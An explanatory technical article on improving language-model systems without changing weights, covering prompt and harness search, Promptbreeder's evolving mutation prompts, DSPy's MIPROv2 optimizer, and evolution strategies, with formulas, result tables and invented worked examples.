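# Automated search over prompts, code and agent designs with fixed model weights

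## What can be optimized while a model's weights stay fixed

Automated search over prompts, code and agent designs is a family of methods for improving an AI system without changing the weights of the model inside it. A program writes many versions of the text or software around a language model, runs each version on a set of tasks, scores the results and builds on the versions that score well. Early systems searched over single instructions. Later ones rewrite whole programs, and a few rewrite the code of the agent that does the rewriting.

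### Weights, prompts and harnesses

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers in that function, usually billions of them. Training begins with a measure of the model's error on example data. For every weight, calculus gives the rate at which a tiny change in that weight would raise or lower the error. The list of all these rates is the gradient, and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing it, works backwards through the model layer by layer. An optimizer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With θ for the weights, L for the error and α for the step size, one step is

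θ_new = θ_old − α ∇L(θ_old)

and a training run repeats this step many times on successive batches of data.

A prompt is text that the model receives along with the input it has to process, so changing the prompt changes what the model receives but not the function it computes. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into an instruction, which describes the task, and optional examples, which pair sample inputs with correct outputs.

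The harness is everything around the model that shapes its work, prompts included. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, split the harness of a working agent into four parts:

- Context and state: which earlier steps the model sees, and what the harness shortens or drops when the history grows too long.
- Agent control: how many turns the agent may take, when it switches from planning to acting, and what happens if it repeats a failed command.
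- Action interface: the code that turns the model's output into shell commands, file edits or mouse clicks, and formats what comes back.
- Verification and recovery: checks that run when the agent tries to stop, such as a test suite, with failures going back to the model for repair.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness differently. It describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where Σ is the "scaffold" and consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold excludes the temporary state of a single job, such as the conversation so far, which the system normally discards when the job ends. An agent therefore changes its scaffold when it saves a new tool for all later conversations, but not when it takes notes that last for only one conversation.

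*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the harness around one fixed model produced a sixfold difference in performance on the same benchmark. Token use per solved task can also vary tenfold between harnesses, according to Shah and Kathrotia. Engineers still write most harnesses by hand, reading failed runs and adjusting the code. Automated search takes over this work.

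### The loop and its objective

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) gives a general version of the search that covers several earlier prompt optimizers. A proposer writes a candidate, and the system runs it on a batch of tasks. Each complete attempt at one task is a rollout. A scorer grades the rollouts, the optimizer records the average, and the next proposal draws on that record. When the budget runs out, the optimizer returns the highest-scoring candidate. The same loop works for harness code, although the proposer there usually reads logs of failed runs before writing. Systems differ in how much of the record the proposer receives, and in whether the search follows a single best candidate or keeps an archive of earlier candidates from which it can branch.

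In symbols, let x be a task, drawn from the distribution D of tasks that the system will meet. Let τ be the rollout that the model with weights θ produces inside harness h, and R(x, τ) the score of that rollout. The search looks for

h* = arg max over h of E[ R(x, τ) ], with x drawn from D and θ held constant.

E stands for the expected value, the average score over all tasks the system might face and over the randomness in the model's answers. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the search uses the average on a development set, the tasks on which it scores and chooses candidates. Shah and Kathrotia add the conditions that the harness must stay within a budget of tokens per task and do no worse than the starting harness on a separate validation split.

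Holding h constant and maximizing the expression over θ instead gives the objective of reinforcement learning on the model. Ren and colleagues write both kinds of update this way, with one variable fixed and the other optimized.

In an invented example of the loop, a company wants a language model to sort support tickets into billing, technical and account problems, and its staff have labelled 50 tickets by hand. With the starting prompt, the model sorts 31 of the 50 correctly. A second model reads the 19 mistakes and writes two revised prompts. One adds a rule that a failed payment counts as billing even when the customer quotes an error message, and with it the model gets 36 right. The other asks for a long explanation before each answer, and the score falls to 29. The search keeps the first revision and could start another round from it, but in this example it stops there. The company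 then tests the chosen prompt on a held-out set of 50 tickets that the search never used, and the model sorts 33 correctly.

The drop from 36 to 33 is unsurprising. On 50 tasks, chance alone gives a success rate a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for its test sets of 40 to 50 tasks. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also biases the result upwards. If all three prompts had a true accuracy of 62 percent and their errors were independent, the best of the three would still average about 34 out of 50. The bias is smaller here because the prompts are tested on the same tickets, so their errors overlap. A search over hundreds of candidates has many more chances to pick a lucky one, which is one way that overfitting to the development set arises. The held-out score, compared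 with the starting prompt's score on the same unseen tickets, gives an unbiased estimate only as long as nobody uses it to choose a prompt. If the company is unhappy with the 33 and tries more prompts on those tickets, the tickets become a second development set.

### Searching without gradients

Ordinary training, which relies on gradients, would not find h*. Text is discrete, so there is no small step from "list" toward "summarize" for a gradient to describe. Harness code is not differentiable either, because a shell command or a rule that stops the agent after 40 turns has no useful rate of change. Many of the best models are also available only through an API, a paid connection for sending and receiving text. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, give this as a reason why fine-tuning, meaning further training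 for a specific task, may be impossible. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues define their problem as one with no access to weights, gradients or even the probabilities behind the model's words.

That leaves derivative-free optimization, which tries different versions and compares their scores. Evaluating a prompt yields only a single number and perhaps a log of what went wrong, which is much less information than a backward pass through a model gives by computing a direction for every weight. The candidates therefore have to be good guesses, and three families of search have developed that generate them in different ways.

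Statistical methods fit a predictive model that takes little compute to run, called a surrogate, to the scores seen so far and use it to decide which combination to test next. The MIPRO optimizer does this with instructions and examples written in advance. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, who introduced MIPRO, note the drawback that what the surrogate learns cannot improve the instructions and examples themselves. Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates, alter some (mutation), combine others (crossover) and build the next generation from the high scorers, often using a language model to make the alterations. In the third family, a language model reads the failures and writes a revision meant to fix them. These families overlap, and several of the better-known systems combine an evolving population with revisions of this kind.

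Some work in the third family calls written feedback on a prompt a "textual gradient" and each revision a step of gradient descent. Melcer and colleagues tested this comparison by giving the optimizer wrong answers, which should make the prompt worse if the feedback behaves like a gradient. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of expert science questions, a logic puzzle and an arithmetic task with made-up operators, and found no significant loss of accuracy from training on incorrect labels. Removing the answers altogether did lower accuracy on the logic puzzle. They attribute this to the optimizer mostly improving the format of answers and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely learning much from a particular question. Most of the evidence comes from the 30 runs per setting that did not check each new prompt on validation questions. Only five runs per setting included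 that check, too few to rule out sizeable effects.

Singh and colleagues drop the search loop. They give a coding agent a fixed collection of past rollouts and ask it to write a better prompt in one pass, without further testing, for about $1.60. When every method had only those rollouts, the single pass beat GEPA, a leading search method, on three of four benchmarks. One of those wins was 40.0 to 39.2 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful with 40 test tasks. GEPA won on the fourth benchmark, spreadsheet tasks, by more than nine points. When the search methods also had extra validation data and could run new rollouts, the single pass led on two of the four. Part of the gain from search may therefore come from a capable model analyzing the evidence carefully, and repeated scoring may add most when many rollouts are available.

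### Gradients and weight changes are separate properties

Discussions of these methods often treat "no gradients" and "no change to the weights" as the same thing. All four combinations exist.

| | Weights change | Weights stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradients by backpropagation** | Ordinary training, including most reinforcement learning on language models | Soft prompts |
| **Scores only** | Evolution strategies on weights | Search over prompts, code and harnesses |

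Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of such vectors that need not correspond to any words. Because vectors vary continuously, gradient descent can tune them while the model's weights stay fixed. This tuning requires access to the model's internals, and the finished prompt is a block of numbers that nobody can read. The survey by Cui and colleagues also covers methods that use gradients to choose which words of an ordinary text prompt to replace, and others that adjust soft prompts using only scores.

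Evolution strategies fill the opposite corner. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each round their program makes 30 altered copies of the model by adding random noise to every weight, and scores the answers that each copy gives. It then shifts the original weights towards the noise patterns that scored above average and away from the rest:

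θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙ εₙ

Here N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, and Zₙ is that copy's standardized score. The test task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target number. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points. With the same number of scored answers, the better of two configurations of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, raised it by 21.4 points.

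Later work casts doubt on that lead. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison on two models and found evolution strategies and GRPO within 3 to 4 points of each other. The results may differ because of the GRPO implementation or its settings. The 2026 paper also found that evolution strategies cause the model to forget earlier abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes this forgetting as significant on models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reports that the paper that found it attributed it to larger updates spread over more of the weights.

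Evolution strategies can also train a model from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduced the computation this method needs by building the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices, and used it to train a small language model with up to 1,048,576 altered copies per update. The model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. This shows that the approach works, but it is weak evidence about which method is better, because the second model had a different architecture and number format. The thin matrices barely reduce the accuracy of the estimate. The formula in a later analysis, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), implies that they add about 0.1 percent to the sampling variance for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

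In the lower row of the table, "scores only" means that no one computes the gradient by backpropagation. An average of noise patterns weighted by their scores is still an estimate of a gradient, as Sarkar and colleagues show. Text has no equivalent, because there is no way to take the weighted average of 30 prompts. LoRA, a common form of training that needs relatively few resources, stores the original matrices untouched but adds a trained matrix to each. It belongs in the column for changed weights because the model then computes with different numbers.

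Some recent systems update both the harness and the weights. *SIA* (2026) presents weight updates as a means of improvement that earlier self-improving agents lacked. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model that solves tasks and edits its own harness. It reports results comparable to those of Meta-Harness, which keeps the weights fixed, on the same text classification task.

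Ren and colleagues still distinguish changes to the scaffold from changes to the weights. Scaffold changes are typically faster to make, easier to undo and open to inspection, while weight changes are slower and affect the model's behaviour across many tasks. New tools or a new memory also alter what the agent can do and observe, which standard reinforcement learning treats as fixed. But both approaches have the same objective, rely on scored attempts and need held-out tasks. Whether a search with fixed weights is effectively training matters to engineers choosing between the two, and to legislators whose rules count the computation used to train a model. The answer depends on how much such searches improve performance, and on whether the gains come from something new or from abilities the fixed weights already held.

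## Promptbreeder: evolving prompts and the instructions that rewrite them

Two earlier systems established the approach of searching for prompts by having a language model propose them. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). It shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs, asks what instruction could have produced them, samples many replies and keeps the instruction that scores best. On 24 short language tasks, the chosen instructions always did at least as well as human-written ones. Zhou and colleagues also tried further rounds, in which the model wrote variants of the best instructions. The pool as a whole improved, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so they left the extra rounds out of the default method. OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023),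 gives the model more information when asking for a better prompt, including earlier prompts with their scores, a description of the task and a few sample questions.

In both systems, researchers write the request for new prompts, and it stays the same throughout the search. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, lets the request evolve along with the prompts. A later conference paper (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024) describes the system more fully.

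### How a generation works

Each candidate in Promptbreeder is a bundle of text called a unit of evolution, which usually contains two task prompts and one mutation prompt. To answer a question, the model first receives the question with the first task prompt and writes some working. It then receives that working with the second task prompt and gives the answer. The mutation prompt is an instruction for rewriting a task prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt," and isn't used to answer questions. In few-shot runs, the unit also contains two or three worked examples, which are the model's own earlier solutions that led to correct answers.

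The user supplies a short description of the problem. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The program joins this description to a mutation prompt and a "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step". It draws both at random from hand-written lists of 56 mutation prompts and 39 thinking styles. The model continues the combined text, and its continuation becomes a task prompt. The program does this twice for each of 50 units to create the starting population.

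The program scores a unit by running it on 100 questions drawn at random from the training questions, which serve as the development set. It selects units by binary tournament. It picks two at random, compares their scores and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Each generation pairs off all the units, so it replaces half of them.

Because every unit gets a different batch of questions, luck affects the outcome. A unit with a true accuracy of 80 percent would lose to one with 75 percent about one time in five. Scoring every unit on the same small batch would reduce the noise, but Fernando and colleagues thought it might favour prompts that do worse on new questions.

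For each mutation the program picks one of nine operators with equal probability. They fall into five classes:

- Direct mutation: the model rewrites a task prompt as the unit's mutation prompt directs, or writes a new one from the problem description alone.
- Mutation from a list: the model receives a list of task prompts and continues it. The list holds either the current population, without near-duplicates, or earlier prompts from the unit's line of descent that were once the best in the population.
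- Hypermutation: the model writes a new mutation prompt and immediately applies it to the task prompt.
- Lamarckian mutation: the model receives solutions that reached the right answer and guesses the instruction behind them, much as in APE.
- Crossover and shuffling: after one mutation in ten, a task prompt from another unit replaces the unit's own. The program also swaps new worked examples for old ones.

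Unlike OPRO, Promptbreeder leaves scores out of the lists of prompts it shows the model. When the researchers reversed the scores in a test, the model's new prompts were no different, which suggests that it was not using them. The model also tended to imitate the last items on a list. One operator therefore orders the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that they run from best to worst. This false statement made the new prompts more varied.

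Hypermutation is what sets Promptbreeder apart from its forerunners. Let P be a task prompt, M a mutation prompt and H a hyper-mutation prompt, with + for joining two texts. An ordinary mutation is

P′ = LLM(M + P)

and hypermutation adds a step before it:

M′ = LLM(H + M), then P′ = LLM(M′ + P)

H is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". In a second version of the operator, the model writes M′ from the problem description and a random thinking style, without using M.

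In an invented example, unit A has the task prompts "List the numbers in the problem and what each one counts" and "Now give the total", and the mutation prompt "Explain the instruction as a patient teacher would". The program pairs A, which gets 71 of 100 questions right, with unit B, which gets 64. It copies A and randomly picks hypermutation as the way to change the copy. Given the hypermutation prompt H and the copy's mutation prompt, the model writes a new mutation prompt, "Turn the instruction into short steps that a pupil can check". The model then applies the new mutation prompt to the first task prompt and writes "List each number with its unit. Choose the operation. Check that the answer fits the question." The changed copy replaces B.

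In the next generation, the program tests the copy on 100 new questions. If the copy loses its tournament, the new mutation prompt disappears with it, however good that prompt was. The tournament never scores mutation prompts directly, so a mutation prompt survives when the task prompts in its unit do well, even if another operator produced them.

### Results from 2023

Fernando and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023, both to write the prompts and to answer the questions. Runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations, after which they evaluated the unit with the best development score on the test questions. A run of 20 generations required scoring about 100,000 answers, used about 301 million tokens and took an estimated 12 hours. Later models have surpassed PaLM 2-L, so the scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the search.

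The table gives percent accuracy for prompts without worked examples. The hand-written prompts are "Let's think step by step" and two versions of Plan-and-Solve, which tells the model to make a plan first. The middle column comes from a baseline that appeared only in the 2024 paper. This baseline uses the starting procedure to generate 2,000 prompts but doesn't evolve them.

| Test | Best of three hand-written prompts | 2,000 starting prompts, no evolution | Promptbreeder |
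|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (maths) | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq (maths) | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| AddSub (maths) | 74.4 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 86.7 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| AQuA-RAT (maths) | 40.2 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 66.5 | 65.5 | 83.9 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 77.9 | 81.9 | 85.4 |

Promptbreeder leads in every row, and on GSM8K it also beat the prompts from APE (77.9) and OPRO (80.2). On AddSub, AQuA-RAT and StrategyQA, it beat the hand-written prompts by 13 to 22 points, but its prompts already had most of that lead before evolution, which added only 2 to 4 points. Evolution made a large difference only on GSM8K, where it added 18.4 points, compared with an average of 2.2 on the other seven tests. Some of these differences may be noise, since the smallest datasets have only about 200 test questions and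 the paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated runs.

Another baseline raises more doubt because it scored 87.8 on AddSub and 85.3 on CommonsenseQA, practically the same as the evolved prompts. According to the caption to the results, this baseline used the plain problem description as both task prompts. The main text instead describes it as a Promptbreeder run that starts from the plain description, so it is unclear whether any search took place.

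Part of the improvement probably came from more outputs containing a usable answer, rather than from better reasoning. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half right, yet "Let's think step by step" scored only 37.3 percent, which suggests that many outputs did not contain a usable yes or no. That would fit the later finding by Melcer and colleagues about answer format.

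The wording of the winning prompts also seems to matter less than one might expect. The best GSM8K prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". The researchers' task description for CommonsenseQA wrongly called the questions maths problems, and the evolved prompt kept the mistake. In the few-shot runs, the best first task prompt for SVAMP was a pair of dates, but accuracy was still 93.7 percent. Fernando and colleagues explain that the worked examples dominate in such runs, and the instructions often drift into nonsense.

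### How far the self-improvement goes

Fernando and colleagues call Promptbreeder "self-referential self-improvement" because it improves both prompts and the way it improves them. During a run, the task prompts, mutation prompts, worked examples and temperature, which controls how random the model's proposals are, all change. The designers fix everything else: the operators and their odds, the tournament, the population size, the two-step form of answering and the scorer. They also wrote H, which never changes, so the self-reference stops after one level.

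The search also depends on the task description a person gives it. Replacing the GSM8K description with "Write a poem" lowered the evolved prompts' score from 83.9 percent to 57.7 percent.

To test whether evolving the mutation prompts helps, the researchers replaced the two hypermutation operators with ordinary mutation. The population's average score fell by 16.4 points on StrategyQA, but by an average of only 1.5 points on the other seven datasets, and it rose on one of those. Starting from the plain problem description instead of varied prompts lowered scores more, by an average of 8.7 points over all eight datasets. The runs were small, with 10 units and 200 evaluations each. The researchers measured the average unit's score on development questions, so the results cannot show whether hypermutation improves the best prompt's score on held-out questions.

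On GSM8K, the version of hypermutation that ignores the old mutation prompt produced a unit that scored higher than its parent 42 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the version that rewrites the old prompt and 12 percent for direct mutation. The most successful operator therefore gets a new instruction from the model instead of building on an evolved one.

Three of the six most successful mutation prompts from a GSM8K run also match or nearly match lines that the researchers wrote. The top one, which produced a better task prompt 24 percent of the time, is H with a different spelling of "summarize". The runner-up, which asks for short and simple sentences, does appear to be new and succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Promptbreeder clearly varies its own rewriting instructions, but there is little evidence that it gets better at rewriting over a run. Fernando and colleagues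 describe the system as a way to extract knowledge that the model already has.

### What later prompt search kept and dropped

Later search methods kept the basic loop, which is why Singh and colleagues group them with APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder. Some, such as GEPA, also still evolve a population. The biggest change is in the information the proposer receives. Promptbreeder's operators give the model earlier prompts and correct solutions, but never the questions it got wrong, whereas GEPA has a model diagnose failed attempts before it revises a prompt.

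Evolving mutation prompts has not become standard practice. Singh and colleagues give their coding agent one fixed instruction. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed request for new prompts, but it trains the model that proposes them by reinforcement learning and keeps the model that answers the questions frozen. Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have since applied the idea of a search that rewrites its own procedure to code rather than prompts.

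Although *p1* changes the weights of its proposer, its analysis of noise also applies to searches with fixed weights. Suppose a search tries N prompts on one question and samples M answers with each. If prompt n has a true success rate pₙ, and p̄ is the average of these rates, the expected variance of the measured scores r̂ across prompts is

E[Var(r̂)] = (N−1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1−pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

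The first term comes from chance in the answers and shrinks as M grows, while the second comes from real differences between the prompts. If the first term dominates, a tournament picks winners mostly by luck. Gao and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model. On IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the prompts differed a lot, and both GEPA and reinforcement learning on the proposer raised accuracy. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, chance dominated and neither method helped.

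Adding more questions can make this worse, because different AIME questions favoured different prompts and averaging over all 30 gave the prompts similar scores. Gao and colleagues select a small set of questions, two by default, on which the prompts differ most. A system prompt found with two AIME questions improved results on other reasoning tests and worked on a larger model. Promptbreeder instead draws its batches from the whole training set, which protects against overfitting to a few questions but can hide differences between prompts when the questions vary widely.

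## MIPROv2 in DSPy: statistical search over instructions and examples

Promptbreeder evolves two prompts that lead to one answer. Many applications instead chain several model calls, with database searches or other code in between, and each call needs its own prompt. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) introduced *DSPy*, an open-source Python framework for building such programs without hand-written prompts. They compare writing prompts by hand to setting a classifier's weights by hand. MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimizers, is a newer version of the statistical optimizer MIPRO.

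### Programs without hand-written prompts

In DSPy, a programmer declares each model call by its inputs and outputs. This declaration, or signature, can be as short as `question -> answer`. A module combines a signature with a prompting technique. `Predict` asks the model for the output directly, while `ChainOfThought` makes it write out some reasoning first. The following program answers a question in two steps, by writing a search query and then reading the results:

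```python
class SearchAndAnswer(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.write_query = dspy.ChainOfThought("question -> search_query")
        self.read = dspy.ChainOfThought("passages, question -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
        query = self.write_query(question=question).search_query
        passages = search(query)   # ordinary code, no model call
        return self.read(passages=passages, question=question)
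```

The code contains no prompts. DSPy builds a basic one for each module from the field names, and a "compiler" then improves it by adding worked examples or rewriting the instruction. The compiler needs the program, some training questions and a scorer, which DSPy calls a metric. Here the metric grades only the final answer, so the user doesn't have to label the steps in between or know what a good search query looks like.

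The 2023 version of DSPy focused on worked examples, which it collected by bootstrapping. The compiler runs the program on training questions. Whenever the final answer passes the metric, the compiler saves each module's inputs and outputs as examples for later prompts. On the GSM8K maths problems, GPT-3.5 solved 72.9 percent of the test questions with bootstrapped examples of reasoning, compared with 72.4 percent when people had written the reasoning.

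Bootstrapping also improved a program that had no field for reasoning. Two rounds raised GPT-3.5's score from 25.2 to 61.7 percent. Khattab and colleagues read the resulting prompts and found that these let the model reason inside the answer field, which did not count against it because the metric scored only the final number.

### The algorithm

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues extended the search to instructions with MIPRO, and MIPROv2 keeps its three stages:

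1. **Collect examples.** The optimizer bootstraps several alternative sets of examples for each module. By default, DSPy puts up to four bootstrapped examples and up to four ordinary labelled ones in a set.
2. **Propose instructions.** A proposer model reads the training data in batches, notes any patterns and condenses its notes into two or three sentences. It also summarizes the program's code. It then writes candidate instructions for each module, using both summaries, some bootstrapped examples and a random tip, such as to keep the instruction simple or to describe a high-stakes situation.
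3. **Search the combinations.** In each trial, the optimizer picks one instruction and one example set for every module and scores the program on a small batch of questions, 35 by default. After every five trials, it tests the combination with the best average so far on the full validation set. At the end it returns the combination with the highest full score.

MIPRO scored combinations on the training questions, whereas MIPROv2 uses a validation set, which serves as its development set.

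With 10 instructions and 10 example sets for each of the two modules above, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. A run of 50 trials covers at most 0.5 percent of them. If the validation set has 300 questions, and the run uses 35 questions per trial plus 10 evaluations on the full set, it executes the program 50 × 35 + 10 × 300 = 4,750 times. Testing every combination on all 300 questions would take 3 million executions.

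Even 50 combinations chosen at random would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the best 5 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Recognizing a good one is harder, because at an accuracy near 50 percent, a score from 35 questions has a standard error of more than 8 percentage points. The optimizer therefore checks the highest-scoring combinations on the full set.

### How the Parzen estimator chooses

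MIPROv2 picks combinations with a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. A Parzen estimator uses a limited sample to estimate how common different values are, much like smoothing a histogram. According to *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023), "tree-structured" means the method can handle settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value. MIPROv2 has no settings of this kind.

The estimator ranks past trials by score and splits them into a good group and the rest. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives 15 percent as an example of the good group's share. Let γ be that share, l(x) the estimated frequency of option x in the good group and g(x) its frequency in the rest. The estimator favours the option with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). By Bayes' rule, the same option has the highest estimated chance of landing in the good group:

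P(good | x) = γ l(x) / [γ l(x) + (1 − γ) g(x)]

In an invented example, the optimizer has finished 20 trials and must choose among ten instructions for the query step. Three trials are in the good group, and two of those used instruction A. To smooth the frequencies, the estimator adds one imaginary trial to each group and divides it evenly among the ten instructions. Instruction A's smoothed frequency in the good group is then l = (2 + 0.1)/(3 + 1) = 0.525.

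| Instruction | Uses in 3 good trials | Uses in 17 other trials | l/g | Estimated chance of a good trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 8.6 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 4% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 44% |

The estimator rates A, which has done well, highest. It rates C, which has not been tried, far above B, which has failed twice. The search therefore keeps trying new options without spending many trials on those that have already done badly.

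Choosing each part separately would miss combinations that work only together, such as an instruction that helps only with a particular set of examples. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues therefore use a multivariate version of the search method from the software library Optuna, which models the choices jointly. *dspy optuna prompt optimization* (bsbarkur, 2026) quotes the line of MIPROv2's code that turns this version on.

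A short run gives the search little data, however. If 50 trials were spread evenly in the example with 10,000 combinations, each instruction or example set would appear five times, but any particular pair from two different slots would appear only 0.5 times on average. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest keeping the number of options per slot below the number of trials divided by the number of slots. With 50 trials and four slots, the limit is 12.5, so ten options per slot is below it.

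### One score for several steps

When the two-step program gives a wrong answer, the query may have failed to retrieve the right article, or the second call may have misread it. The metric scores only the answer, so the optimizer has to infer which prompt was at fault, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. MIPROv2 handles it by varying all the parts at once over many trials. If a query instruction keeps appearing in high-scoring combinations with different answering prompts, the estimator credits that instruction.

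Opsahl-Ong and colleagues considered two alternatives. The first changes one module at a time, so the cause of any change in score is clear. In early tests it was no more effective and took much longer. Changing one module may also show no benefit until another improves, as when a better query doesn't help because the answering step is still weak. The second, based on OPRO, gives the proposer earlier instructions and their scores so that it can infer what helped. The main version of this second method shows each module's history separately and treats the whole program's score as if it measured that module's instruction.

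Bootstrapping assigns credit more crudely, because every step in a run with a correct final answer becomes a possible example, even if the search query was useless and the model produced the answer from memory. If the metric's results vary from run to run, examples are also selected partly by luck, as the DSPy documentation page *BootstrapFewShot family* warns. The later search can reject a bad set of examples, but it can't remove individual examples from the set.

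### The 2024 experiments

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with programs of one to four modules. The programs ran on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, while GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions. The table gives average test scores over five runs. For optimizing instructions alone and examples alone, it shows the best of the methods they tried.

| Task | No optimization | Instructions only | Examples only | MIPRO (both) |
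|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic with negations) | 69.1 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA (questions needing two articles) | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA with formatting rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (flower species) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
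| Heart disease diagnosis | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

MIPRO has the highest average score on five tasks, although its 0.2-point lead on HotPotQA is not statistically significant. The paper's headline gain of up to 13 points is over optimizing examples alone, on the HotPotQA variant with formatting rules. MIPRO's lead over optimizing instructions alone on that variant is under 9 points.

Examples helped more than instructions on every task except that variant. Its rules required names of people in lower case, names of places without punctuation, dates followed by "Peace!" and everything else in capitals. A few examples can't convey all these rules, but the starting instruction stated them, and the search could build on it. The misspelling in the Iris prompt was originally an accident, and rewriting the instruction helped correct it.

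The unoptimized program scored 26.8 percent on heart disease, which is below chance for a yes-or-no task. As with Promptbreeder on StrategyQA, part of the gain may therefore come from fixing unusable answers or correcting a consistent bias. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues argue that good examples do more than show the model the answer format, because scores varied widely between example sets. On ScoNe and HoVer, the examples came from the much stronger GPT-4o, so the gains there don't show how much Llama could have improved with examples from its own successful runs.

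MIPRO may also have overfit on Iris. It scored 98.4 percent on the training flowers but 88.6 percent on the test flowers, while the examples-only method fell only from 95.2 to 94.1. The test set has 75 flowers, so the two methods' test scores differ by about four flowers per run.

The proposer's background information didn't help on every task. When the researchers removed it from the OPRO-based method, the score on HoVer fell from 32.5 to 25.7, but the score on ScoNe rose from 73.5 to 76.1. A variant called MIPRO++ therefore uses the estimator to tune the proposer's settings, such as whether it sees the data summary and which tip it gets. Among the instruction-only methods, this raised the score on ScoNe from 71.5 to 75.7 and on HotPotQA from 36.8 to 39.3, but made little difference on HoVer.

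### Training vocabulary and weight tuning

DSPy's developers describe it in the language of machine learning. Khattab and colleagues compare modules to the layers of a neural network. The search algorithm, originally called a "teleprompter", is now called an "optimizer". It "compiles" a program against a training set, and in DSPy's documentation the program's "parameters" include both prompts and model weights. A user calls the same `compile` function whether the optimizer rewrites text or fine-tunes the model.

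The shared vocabulary alone doesn't show that prompt search is training, because the practice differs in some ways. For prompt optimizers, DSPy's developers suggest using 20 percent of the data for training and 80 percent for validation, and note that deep learning often does the opposite. That split makes sense when a prompt holds only a few examples but the search needs reliable scores to choose between candidates. The search produces a text file that a person can read. DSPy's selection guide, *Optimizers*, also lists "training compute" as a drawback of fine-tuning but not of prompt optimization.

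DSPy can also combine prompt optimization with fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) introduced BetterTogether, which alternates between optimizing prompts and weights. The paper optimized prompts with a random search over bootstrapped examples, not with MIPROv2. To optimize the weights, BetterTogether runs the program on the training questions, keeps the successful runs, replaces their optimized prompts with plain ones, and fine-tunes the model on them using LoRA. This is distillation, since the model learns to reproduce behaviour that first came from a better prompt.

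Soylu and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotPotQA, GSM8K and Iris. Tuning both prompts and weights gave the best result in seven of the nine pairs of model and task. It beat the best prompt-only result by 7.4 points for Mistral on Iris and by 0.6 to 3.8 points in the other six.

Prompt search alone beat weight tuning alone in all eight pairings of model and task where both were possible. In the ninth, Llama 2 on Iris, the plain program got nothing right, so there were no successful runs for weight tuning to train on. Prompt search raised the score to 56.7 percent, which provided some successful runs. Weight tuning followed by a second round of prompt search then brought the score to 65.3 percent.

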